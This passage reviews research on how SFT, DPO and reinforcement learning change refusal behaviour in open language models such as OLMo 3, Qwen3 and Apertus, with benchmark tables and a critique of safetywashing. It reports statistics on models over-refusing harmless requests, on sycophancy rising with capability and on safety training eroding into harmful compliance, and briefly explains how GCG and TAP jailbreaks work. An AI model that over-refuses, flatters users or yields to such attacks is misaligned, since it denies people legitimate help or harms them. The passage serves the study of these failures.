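The numbers in this example are invented, but *Unintentional Unalignment* found the same kind of shift in practice. The researchers used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, with preference pairs built from each model's own answers. The training moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, which made the models less safe. The researchers prevented this by discarding pairs with a high CHES score, a measure they introduced to identify the pairs that cause the shift.

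Refusal erosion on UltraFeedback may involve a related weakness. DPO compares the model with its SFT version only on the two answers in each pair. If the data contain few harmful requests, the loss does little to directly constrain how the model answers them, and those answers can change when training alters parameters they share with ordinary answers. The arithmetic experiment fits this explanation, since its penalty for moving away from the SFT model applied only to answers about arithmetic. The explanation remains a conjecture because the OLMo 2 experiments did not identify the mechanism.

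### Why DPO stops teaching refusal early

The gradient of the loss shows a further problem. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, analysed what happens when the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful help. In the notation used here, the direction in which DPO moves the parameters is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

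The first term in the brackets makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both terms. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and less than 0.01 when it reaches 5. Once the probability of the harmful answer has fallen far enough, DPO almost stops raising the probability of the refusal, even if the refusal is still unlikely. The SFT gradient has no such factor.

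A second weakness is that DPO does not penalise answers outside the preference pair. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update that makes the refusal more likely or the harmful answer less likely may therefore also make an unrelated answer more likely. If that answer gains enough probability, the refusal becomes less likely. This is the same displacement as before, described in terms of the answers that gain probability.

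The researchers tested the analysis by training Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on pairs of safe and harmful answers. After DPO, the tokens of the safe answers had a lower average log-probability than in the original model, as the analysis predicts. But they measured this after inserting the beginning of a harmful answer, so the result does not directly measure how the models respond to a plain request.

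DPO also reduced general ability more than SFT did in the smaller model, Gemma. Its score on HellaSwag, the test of sensible text continuations, fell from 53.6% to 47.8% after DPO and to 51.3% after SFT. Llama 3's score fell from 57.7% to 56.4% with either method. Zhao and colleagues propose splitting the loss in two, with an ordinary SFT term that always raises the probability of the refusal and a separate term that lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

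### Preference pairs that contain refusals

The argument against DPO would be weaker if DPO worked well whenever the preference pairs taught refusal directly. DPO is difficult to compare with SFT because the two methods usually receive different data. *SafeEvo* (2026), for instance, applies both to Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, but its refusals for SFT and its preference pairs for DPO come from different collections, so a difference in results could come from either the loss or the data. Experiments that run DPO after SFT at least show how DPO changes a given model.

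DPO's best result appears to be in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in West Africa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) translated an English safety dataset into Hausa and used it to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. People corrected 3,000 of the machine-translated examples, and another 7,000 were left uncorrected. The researchers tested each version of the model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Google's Gemini as the judge. The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1.

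| Version | Harmful prompts refused | False refusals | Language quality of refusals | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hausa training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 | 0.256 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 | 0.180 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 | 0.260 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 | 0.235 |

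DPO cut false refusals to 11% without lowering the refusal rate for harmful prompts, but the original model already had a slightly lower false refusal rate. The original model's "refusals" of harmful prompts were mostly nonsense, which counted because the judge could only label answers safe or unsafe and the researchers treated every safe answer as a refusal. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model and both DPO versions produced garbled sentences about the shop, while the version with SFT on 3,000 examples told the user in fluent Hausa not to steal.

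Gemini rated 94% to 95% of the refusals after DPO as low quality. On every measure in the table, the DPO versions score close to the model before any Hausa training. DPO appears to have undone most of the effects of SFT, including the false refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse and SFT teaches it how, but their figures are weak evidence that DPO taught this model anything about when to refuse.

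*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* avoids some of these problems because its models could already write Arabic. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then applied DPO. They used 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and harmful help as the rejected one. The main version added 10,000 pairs for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. The test set contained 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. The table leaves out the fifth model, Fanar, because its result for this version of DPO is an estimate.

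| Model | Harmful refused: start | After SFT | After DPO | False refusals: start | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 9.5% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 8.3% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 92.8% | 96.2% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

DPO lowered both refusals of harmful prompts and false refusals in the two Qwen models. In ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model, it lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 4 points and hardly changed false refusals. In Llama 3, the same recipe raised both rates. Three of the models refused fewer harmful prompts after DPO, even though every preference pair with a harmful prompt favoured refusal. Likelihood displacement could cause this, but so could the other half of the data, which favoured helping over refusing.

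For most of these models, DPO moved the balance between caution and helpfulness rather than improving both. Whether Qwen2.5 7B was better before or after DPO depends on how a developer weighs 3 points of correct refusal against 5 points of false refusal. Zbib and colleagues ran each DPO version only once, so the results may differ in another run. With a different set of harmless pairs, two Llama runs that differed in the intended order of the training file had false refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%.

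SFT can also make models refuse harmless prompts. When Zbib and colleagues trained the models on refusals alone, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and both Qwen models did so within 30.

The clearest failure of DPO is in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The developers tried DPO three times to stop the model complying with harmful requests. The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing collection, and the model over-optimised without becoming safer. The second paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had written. The third used about 28,000 pairs from other developers on a newer version of the model, and it also failed to make the model safe.

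The second attempt is the most informative. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of the 16 harmful requests in a separate test. Likelihood displacement cannot explain this, because the preferred refusals had become more likely. Their average $\beta\,\Delta_\theta$ was +0.85, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, or a factor of about 4,900 in probability.

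Even such a large increase can make no visible difference if the starting probability is tiny. A refusal probability of one in a million would rise to about one in 200, so the model would still comply almost every time. DPO rewards the model for ranking two finished answers better, but users see the answer it writes from the first word. The developers therefore warn against judging success by a good training margin without also reading what the model generates.

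The next experiment used SFT on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. Before this step, the newer model refused about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests, with a false refusal rate of 9.2%. The SFT examples differed from the DPO pairs, so part of the difference may come from the data. But when a model almost never refuses, DPO has very little refusal behaviour to strengthen, whereas SFT can directly teach the model the first words of a refusal.

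## OLMo 3 7B: safety measured at every training stage

Most of the evidence on SFT and DPO comes from training runs designed as experiments. To check it against a finished chat model, researchers need the developer's intermediate checkpoints, which few developers publish. Meta, for instance, released only the base and final versions of Llama 2. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in late 2025 with its training data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage. Outsiders can therefore test the 7B model before and after each stage and look up the data that stage used.

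### Three routes from one base checkpoint

The Allen Institute trained three kinds of model from the OLMo 3 7B base checkpoint. The Think model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before its final answer. The Instruct model answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base checkpoint to reinforcement learning.

Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base checkpoint because this worked better. An intermediate version that started from Think SFT averaged 47.8 on ten capability tests, compared with 44.5 for one that did not. By the end of SFT, Instruct had therefore trained on Think's safety examples and then its own.

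### Safety data in SFT and DPO

The safety prompts came from three public collections. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, some of them disguised, and harmless requests that look similar. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should decline for reasons that include false premises as well as harm.

| Stage | Think: safety prompts | Share of data | Instruct: safety prompts | Share of data |
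|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89,642 | 4.0% | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| DPO | 11,881 | 5.9% | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | No safety category | — | No safety category | — |

The Think DPO figures describe the full set of 200,000 pairs. The 7B model trained on about 150,000, so its training set probably contained around 9,000 safety pairs.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated the reasoning traces and answers for Think's safety prompts. For Instruct, the developers removed the traces from the data and replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.

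Ettinger and colleagues also ran small trials to see how each type of data affected capability. Adding safety examples to a trial mix for Think raised the average capability score from 39.2 to 40.9. In a similar trial for Instruct, it lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0, with the largest drop on a Python coding test. In a DPO trial, removing the safety prompts lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0. Safety data therefore did not consistently reduce capability, though these trials did not measure safety.

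### How the preference pairs and rewards work

The DPO pairs mainly contrast a strong model with a weak one. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The developers call this "delta learning", because the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers. SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered an early Think model's average on ten capability tests from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

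The method was designed to improve capability, and its effect on refusal depends on how the two Qwen models responded to harmful requests. If the large model refused and the small one helped, the pair of responses trains OLMo to refuse. If both refused, it trains OLMo to refuse the way the large model does. If both helped, it trains OLMo to help more competently.

The developers also trained Instruct on preference pairs. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt using UltraFeedback's instructions, which have no criterion for harmlessness. The developers used the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one, and made sure that two of the four came from weaker models.

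The DPO loss differs slightly from Zephyr's, because it divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

With $\beta=5$, a fall of 5 in log-probability changes the quantity inside $\sigma$ by 0.5 for a 50-token refusal, but by only 0.05 for a 500-token answer. Long answers therefore do not dominate the loss just because they contain more tokens. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can still improve while both the preferred and rejected answers become less likely.

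In the final stage, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. A program checks answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts. For general chat, Qwen3 32B acts as a judge and gives a score from 0 to 1. The training signal for answer $y_i$ is its advantage over the group's average:

$$A_i=r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}r(x,y_j)$$

If three of the eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.375 and becomes less likely. The developers dropped the usual KL penalty, and the prompts have no safety category, so any change in how the model handles harmful requests is largely a side effect.

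### Unsafe rates after each stage

Ettinger and colleagues report one safety average for each checkpoint except the base, on a set of tests they had already used for OLMo 2. Each average is the mean of three runs, and higher is better.

Latif and colleagues later tested twelve OLMo 3 7B checkpoints: the base, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and five RL-Zero models. They used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench (four others were lost to a loading error) and 1,200 from AILuminate, a test by the industry group MLCommons covering 12 kinds of hazard. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled the final answer safe or unsafe. The last column below gives the results from SORRY-Bench's own judge.

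| Checkpoint | Developers' safety average | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | — | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think, SFT | 65.8 | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 67.7 | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 70.7 | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, SFT | 89.5 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 89.9 | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
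| Instruct, final | 87.6 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

SFT produced by far the largest improvement. Think SFT lowered the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by 30 points, and Instruct SFT, which started from that checkpoint, lowered it by another 6. The judge also counts irrelevant text as safe, so the base checkpoint's 39.0% unsafe rate does not mean it refused the other 61% of requests. The base checkpoint received the requests as plain text to continue, while the later checkpoints received them in a chat template.

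DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both tests. On AILuminate, the number of unsafe answers from Instruct rose from about 58 to about 107. By a rough calculation, this rise is about four standard errors, and the rise for Think is about three. The rises on SORRY-Bench are smaller than two standard errors, but the increases were about 11 points in both branches with that benchmark's own judge.

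The results also vary a little from run to run. When Latif and colleagues repeated the test on the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same settings, the unsafe rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate. The final Instruct model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was also 3.9%, so that result doesn't clearly show that safety declined after SFT. The clear sign of a decline is its 9.8% on AILuminate, which is far above both SFT results. Raising the sampling temperature made little difference up to 1.0, where the SFT checkpoint's unsafe rate was still below 7% on both tests.

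The developers' own average safety score rose after DPO, by 0.4 points for Instruct and 1.9 for Think, even though unsafe rates also rose in the later audit. The results do not contradict each other, because in an average over several tests, a gain on one kind of request can offset a loss on another. But a developer who relied on the average would have had no reason to look for a problem at this stage.

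The preference pairs could explain the rise. Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote many of the rejected answers, gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful requests in the same audit. If it behaved similarly on the DPO prompts, many of its rejected answers to harmful requests were refusals or useless text. DPO would then have made some refusals less likely, and probability could have moved to harmful answers, as it did in the experiments on likelihood displacement. Someone could test this with the published data by removing every pair whose rejected answer is a refusal and rerunning DPO.

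The final stage, reinforcement learning, lowered Think's unsafe rate on both tests, although the AILuminate rate remained above the SFT level. In Instruct, it lowered the rate slightly on SORRY-Bench and raised it slightly on AILuminate. So reinforcement learning without safety prompts does not always erode refusal, although it did when researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model on arithmetic. When Ettinger and colleagues extended this stage from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32B Think model, the safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, a gain they do not explain.

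The Instruct SFT checkpoint was very safe by the standards of the audit. Three commercial systems, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, had unsafe rates of 2.5% to 5.5% on the same two tests. But Latif and colleagues did not test the OLMo checkpoints on harmless requests, so some of this safety could come from excessive caution. DPO may have corrected some false refusals while it raised the unsafe rate.

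### Reinforcement learning straight from the base

The five RL-Zero models show what reinforcement learning does without SFT or DPO. Four were each trained on one kind of task, and the fifth on a mixture.

| Training task | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base checkpoint) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
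| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

General chat training made the model considerably less safe than the base. It fulfilled 89.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, according to the benchmark's own judge. The reward is a plausible cause, because the instructions for judging an answer against a reference list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and similar qualities, but not harm. A model that learns to answer everything well under such a reward will probably answer harmful requests well too.

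The low unsafe rate after instruction-following training is harder to explain. A program checked only whether the answer met constraints such as a word limit, which a refusal can do as easily as a helpful answer, so the training would not have penalised refusals. That does not explain why the unsafe rate fell by almost 29 points. The model may have refused more often or written text that met the constraints without giving useful help. The audit cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measured unsafe answers, not refusals.

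Ettinger and colleagues trained the RL-Zero models with simple prompts written for each task, because chat formats worked much worse when training started from the base model. Latif and colleagues tested the models with chat templates, so some of the differences between the five models could also reflect how well each worked with an unfamiliar format.

### Why the Think branch does not isolate reasoning

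The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model. Latif and colleagues compared the two on the same requests and found a difference of 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, with neither 95% confidence interval including zero. The developers' averages differ more widely, at 70.7 for Think and 87.6 for Instruct.

Think and Instruct differ in several ways besides reasoning, so learning to reason may not explain why Think is less safe. Instruct trained on Think's safety examples and then on 110,295 of its own, and it had a larger share of safety prompts in DPO. The safety answers came from different sources, and Think trained on DeepSeek R1's. Other researchers have found weaker refusal in models like R1, so Think may have picked up some of R1's permissiveness. In the last stage, the two branches trained on different prompts, and Think could write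 up to 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 8,192 for Instruct.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same safety prompts and final answers, but include reasoning traces for only one copy. OLMo 3's published data make this possible.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off without changing the parameters, so the two modes can be compared without any difference in training. Latif and colleagues tested both modes at four model sizes on the combined SORRY-Bench and AILuminate requests.

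| Size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.1% | 58.6% |

Turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate at every size. At 8B, the size closest to OLMo 3 7B, the rise was not statistically significant ($p=0.0535$). Among the 1,626 requests that the 8B model answered in both modes, thinking added a net 28 unsafe answers. Scored by SORRY-Bench's judge, the rise at the same size was more than 21 points, so how large the effect looks depends on what counts as help.

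These figures cover only the final answer. Users of open-weight models can usually read the trace too, and it may contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. At 8B, the judge found unsafe content in 15.5% of the traces. Latif and colleagues also counted responses as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was unsafe. By that measure, thinking raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes, by between 5.2 points (at 8B) and 13.4 points (at 1.7B). Each increase was clearly statistically significant.

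The Qwen3 results make it more plausible that reasoning contributes to the gap between OLMo 3's two branches. But they come from changing how a finished model is used, so they don't measure the effect of a training stage. Training a model to reason could also change how it answers when thinking is off.

### SFT and DPO in other languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured false refusals and capability as well as safety, across dozens of languages. They ran their own SFT and DPO on existing open models instead of testing the developers' intermediate checkpoints, so their results check the general pattern rather than repeat the OLMo 3 audit.

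Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, which makes multilingual safety data hard to produce. The researchers therefore replaced the harmful words in each English request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. A model then translated the harmless template and filled the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with innocent words produced a matching harmless request for measuring false refusals. For some requests, the researchers also replaced the English examples with local organisations, events or institutions.

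They trained for one epoch on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. For DPO, they used pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model had written. They tested on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages and 500 WildGuardMix requests in 44, and OpenAI's judge model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B labelled the answers to both sets. Apertus is a multilingual open model from Switzerland. All figures are percentages.

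| Model and added training | Unsafe: HarmBench | Unsafe: WildGuardMix | False refusals: HarmBench | False refusals: WildGuardMix | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B base | 14.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 60.1 | 49.9 |
| + SFT | 3.3 | 2.6 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 59.1 | 45.2 |
| + SFT and DPO | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 | 46.9 |
| Apertus 8B tuned | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
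| + SFT | 3.0 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| + SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B tuned | 21.5 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| + SFT | 4.3 | 1.5 | 28.4 | 20.2 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned | 15.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| + SFT | 1.7 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

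As in OLMo 3, SFT usually reduced unsafe answers the most. It also raised false refusals in most of the tuned models and weakened mathematical ability in all of them, with Llama's GSM8K score falling by 16 points. The WildGuardMix results may overstate the benefit of training, because the training requests came from the same collection. In Apertus v1.5, a newer model that was already fairly safe, SFT instead raised the unsafe rate on HarmBench from 2.3% to 3.0% and cut false refusals from 23.2% to 13.5%. The Apertus base checkpoint is a poor baseline because its results on the two sets of prompts conflict.

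DPO had raised the unsafe rate in OLMo 3, but here it lowered the rate on both test sets for every model except Llama, where the rate rose by 0.3 points or less. It also reduced false refusals for every model. The preference pairs probably explain much of the difference. Neuwinger and colleagues drew theirs from a model that had just been trained on refusals, while the OLMo 3 developers chose pairs to improve capability. The languages, prompts and judges also differed, so the comparison cannot prove that the pairs were responsible.

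The study also found that the tuned OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of the multilingual HarmBench requests, a weakness that the English-only audit missed. The rate for the larger OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% after translation. Weaker refusal in other languages is unsurprising, because Ettinger and colleagues intended the Think model to work in English and filtered out training answers with more than a little Chinese text. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers to 13.0% of the requests in English and 5.3% after translation.

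False refusals are harder to interpret than unsafe answers. On OR-Bench, OLMo's false refusal rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 52.5% to 26.4% after SFT and rising to 49.8% after DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues found that a judge model classified about 20% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels on the team's own harmless prompts, compared with 91% on its harmful ones. Some of the "false" refusals in the table may therefore have been reasonable.

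## Whether safety scores rise with general capability

In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, extra safety training made tuned models safer but worse at mathematics. This result describes how tuning changes an individual model, whereas researchers compare many models to find out whether more capable ones tend to be safer. More capable models could be safer on average even if safety training makes each of them somewhat less skilled.

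A safety score that mostly tracks general capability will rise whenever a developer trains a bigger model. The developer could then present the gain in capability as progress on safety, which is called safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely dozens of safety tests track general capability.

### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and 26 chat models from eight developers, including Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen1.5. They ran each model on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and GSM8K. They put the results in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1.

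They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. The weights form a vector of length 1, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, and the capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$\text{capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot\mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

If there were only two tests, weighted equally, $\mathrm{PC}_1$ would be about $(0.71, 0.71)$. A model one standard deviation above average on one test and half a standard deviation above on the other would score about $0.71+0.35=1.06$. In the real data, this score captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral AI.

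The researchers normalised the base and chat models separately, so subtracting a base model's score from its chat version's is meaningless. A score of zero means average among base models in one list and average among chat models in the other. If tuning had lowered every model's test results by ten points, the chat scores would still average zero. Gemma 7B scores −0.40 as a base model and −1.15 in its tuned version 1.1, while Llama 2 7B scores −2.47 and −1.86, but these figures don't show that tuning made Gemma less capable or Llama more capable.

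Finally, Ren and colleagues oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer, then computed each one's Spearman rank correlation with the capabilities score. This coefficient depends only on the order of the models. They call it the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage, where 100% means the same order on both scores and −100% the reverse order. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, two of the capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average among chat models.

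### Which safety scores track capability

| Safety test | A higher score means that the model more often... | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picks the true answer | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Converses well, according to GPT-4 | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% |
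| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids guessing about social groups | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | Gives no harmful help | −18.2% | −65.5% |
| HarmBench, GCG attack | Resists the attack | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written attacks | Resists the attack | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| HarmBench, TAP attack | Resists the attack | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| Sycophancy | Avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
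| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −92.5% |

The attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. People wrote some of them, TAP uses another language model to write and refine others, and GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the target model comply.

MT-Bench, which the paper includes as a test of alignment with human preferences, behaves much like another capability test. Zephyr did well on it, yet Xie and colleagues found that the model fulfilled 87.5% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, so a high MT-Bench score does not mean that a model will refuse such requests.

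TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability also depends on the format. When chat models wrote their own answers, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative had a capabilities correlation of 72.9%, compared with 32.8% for the share that were truthful, whether or not they were informative. A weak model can avoid false statements by saying very little, so the score depends more on capability when answers must also be informative.

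More capable models were more sycophantic, and the correlation was almost the same before and after tuning. Preference optimisation therefore can't be the only reason for the correlation, although it may still raise or lower the overall level of sycophancy. In chat models, capability correlated negatively with safety scores on WMDP (−81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity). This is largely because WMDP asks questions about biology, chemistry and computing, and a model loses safety points for answering them correctly.

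The plain HarmBench requests are the closest to the refusal tests used for 7B models. On these requests, more capable base models gave harmful help much more often. This probably reflects competence more than willingness, because a weak base model often replies with irrelevant text, which counts as a failed attack. Among chat models, which developers have trained to refuse some requests, the correlation between capability and safety shrinks to −18.2%, so capability predicts little about whether a model will help.

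Ren and colleagues state that using base models generally does not change their analysis markedly. This is true for sycophancy and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but not for harmful requests, or for ambiguous BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, where the sign of the correlation changes.

### A rank correlation for three 7B models

Three of the 7B chat models have both a capabilities score and a refusal rate on SORRY-Bench. The table ranks them separately by capability and by caution, from most to least, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

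| Chat model | Capabilities score | Rank | Harmful requests refused | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.72 | 1 | 33% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Gemma 7B | −1.15 | 2 | 82% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | −1.86 | 3 | 86% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With $n$ models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{3\times 8}=-1$$

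This is a perfect negative correlation, but with only three models it is almost no evidence of a real relationship. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking gives a coefficient of exactly 1 or −1 a third of the time, and the coefficient's absolute value is never below 0.5.

Gemma's capabilities score is for version 1.1, but its refusal rate is for the Gemma 7B that Xie and colleagues tested, which may be a different version. The refusal rates of Gemma and Llama 2-Chat are also so close that a change of prompt format can reverse their order, which would change the coefficient to −0.5.

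Qwen1.5 7B Chat has the lowest capabilities score of the four families, −2.33, but no refusal rate in this comparison. Adding its refusal rate could change the sign of the correlation. The coefficient for all four models would remain −1 if Qwen refused the most requests, but would be +0.2 if it refused the fewest.

Adding eight chat models of other sizes, from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B, brings the total to 11 and gives a coefficient of −0.44. Even with 11 models, a random order would produce a coefficient at least that far from zero nearly one time in five. The correlation was weaker still across the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested with plain HarmBench requests, although the two tests use different requests and judges.

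### Objections to the method

The choice of models is the easiest part of the study to criticise. Eight of the 26 chat models are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, and five are Llama models. Models from one family share training data and tuning methods, so the 26 models count as far fewer than 26 independent observations. Ren and colleagues chose several model families to avoid skewing the results towards one architecture, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They also left closed models out of the main analysis because some of the tests need access to token probabilities, so the correlations describe open-weight models from one short period.

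Safety scores may also correlate with capability because both depend on the developer's budget. A company that can afford more pretraining can also afford better annotators, more preference data and more safety testing. Ren and colleagues found an 83.1% correlation between TruthfulQA scores and training compute, but this does not separate the effect of compute from that of the developer's other spending. They also found that scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS and MT-Bench rose with capability among base models, which had not been tuned as assistants, so spending on tuning cannot explain the whole pattern on these benchmarks.

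If a safety score usually rises with model size, a higher score is poor evidence of special safety work, whatever causes the rise. The cause does matter for predicting how safe a larger model will be. Making a model larger need not change its refusals much. Llama 2-Chat's capabilities score rises from −1.86 at 7B to 1.21 at 70B, but it fulfilled 14% of SORRY-Bench requests at 7B, 15% at 13B and 12% at 70B. Meta used much the same safety data and reward models at every size. In Latif and colleagues' audit, by contrast, Qwen3 became much safer between 0.6B and 4B.

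Correlations also change as models and training methods change. ANLI is a set of sentence-comparison questions that its creators chose because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured a kind of robustness separate from general capability, but by 2024 its capabilities correlation was 81.5% among chat models. They recommend measuring such correlations again whenever developers adopt new techniques, and by that standard their own figures for 2023 and 2024 models need updating.

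Researchers could keep general capability roughly constant by testing a safety method on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is the version of the bias benchmark BBQ in which the text contains the answer. This version was included for comparison with the ambiguous one, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8%. Google DeepMind still reported it among Gemma's safety results. When Google updated Gemma, the score on this version rose, while the score on the ambiguous version, which is the better measure of bias, fell.

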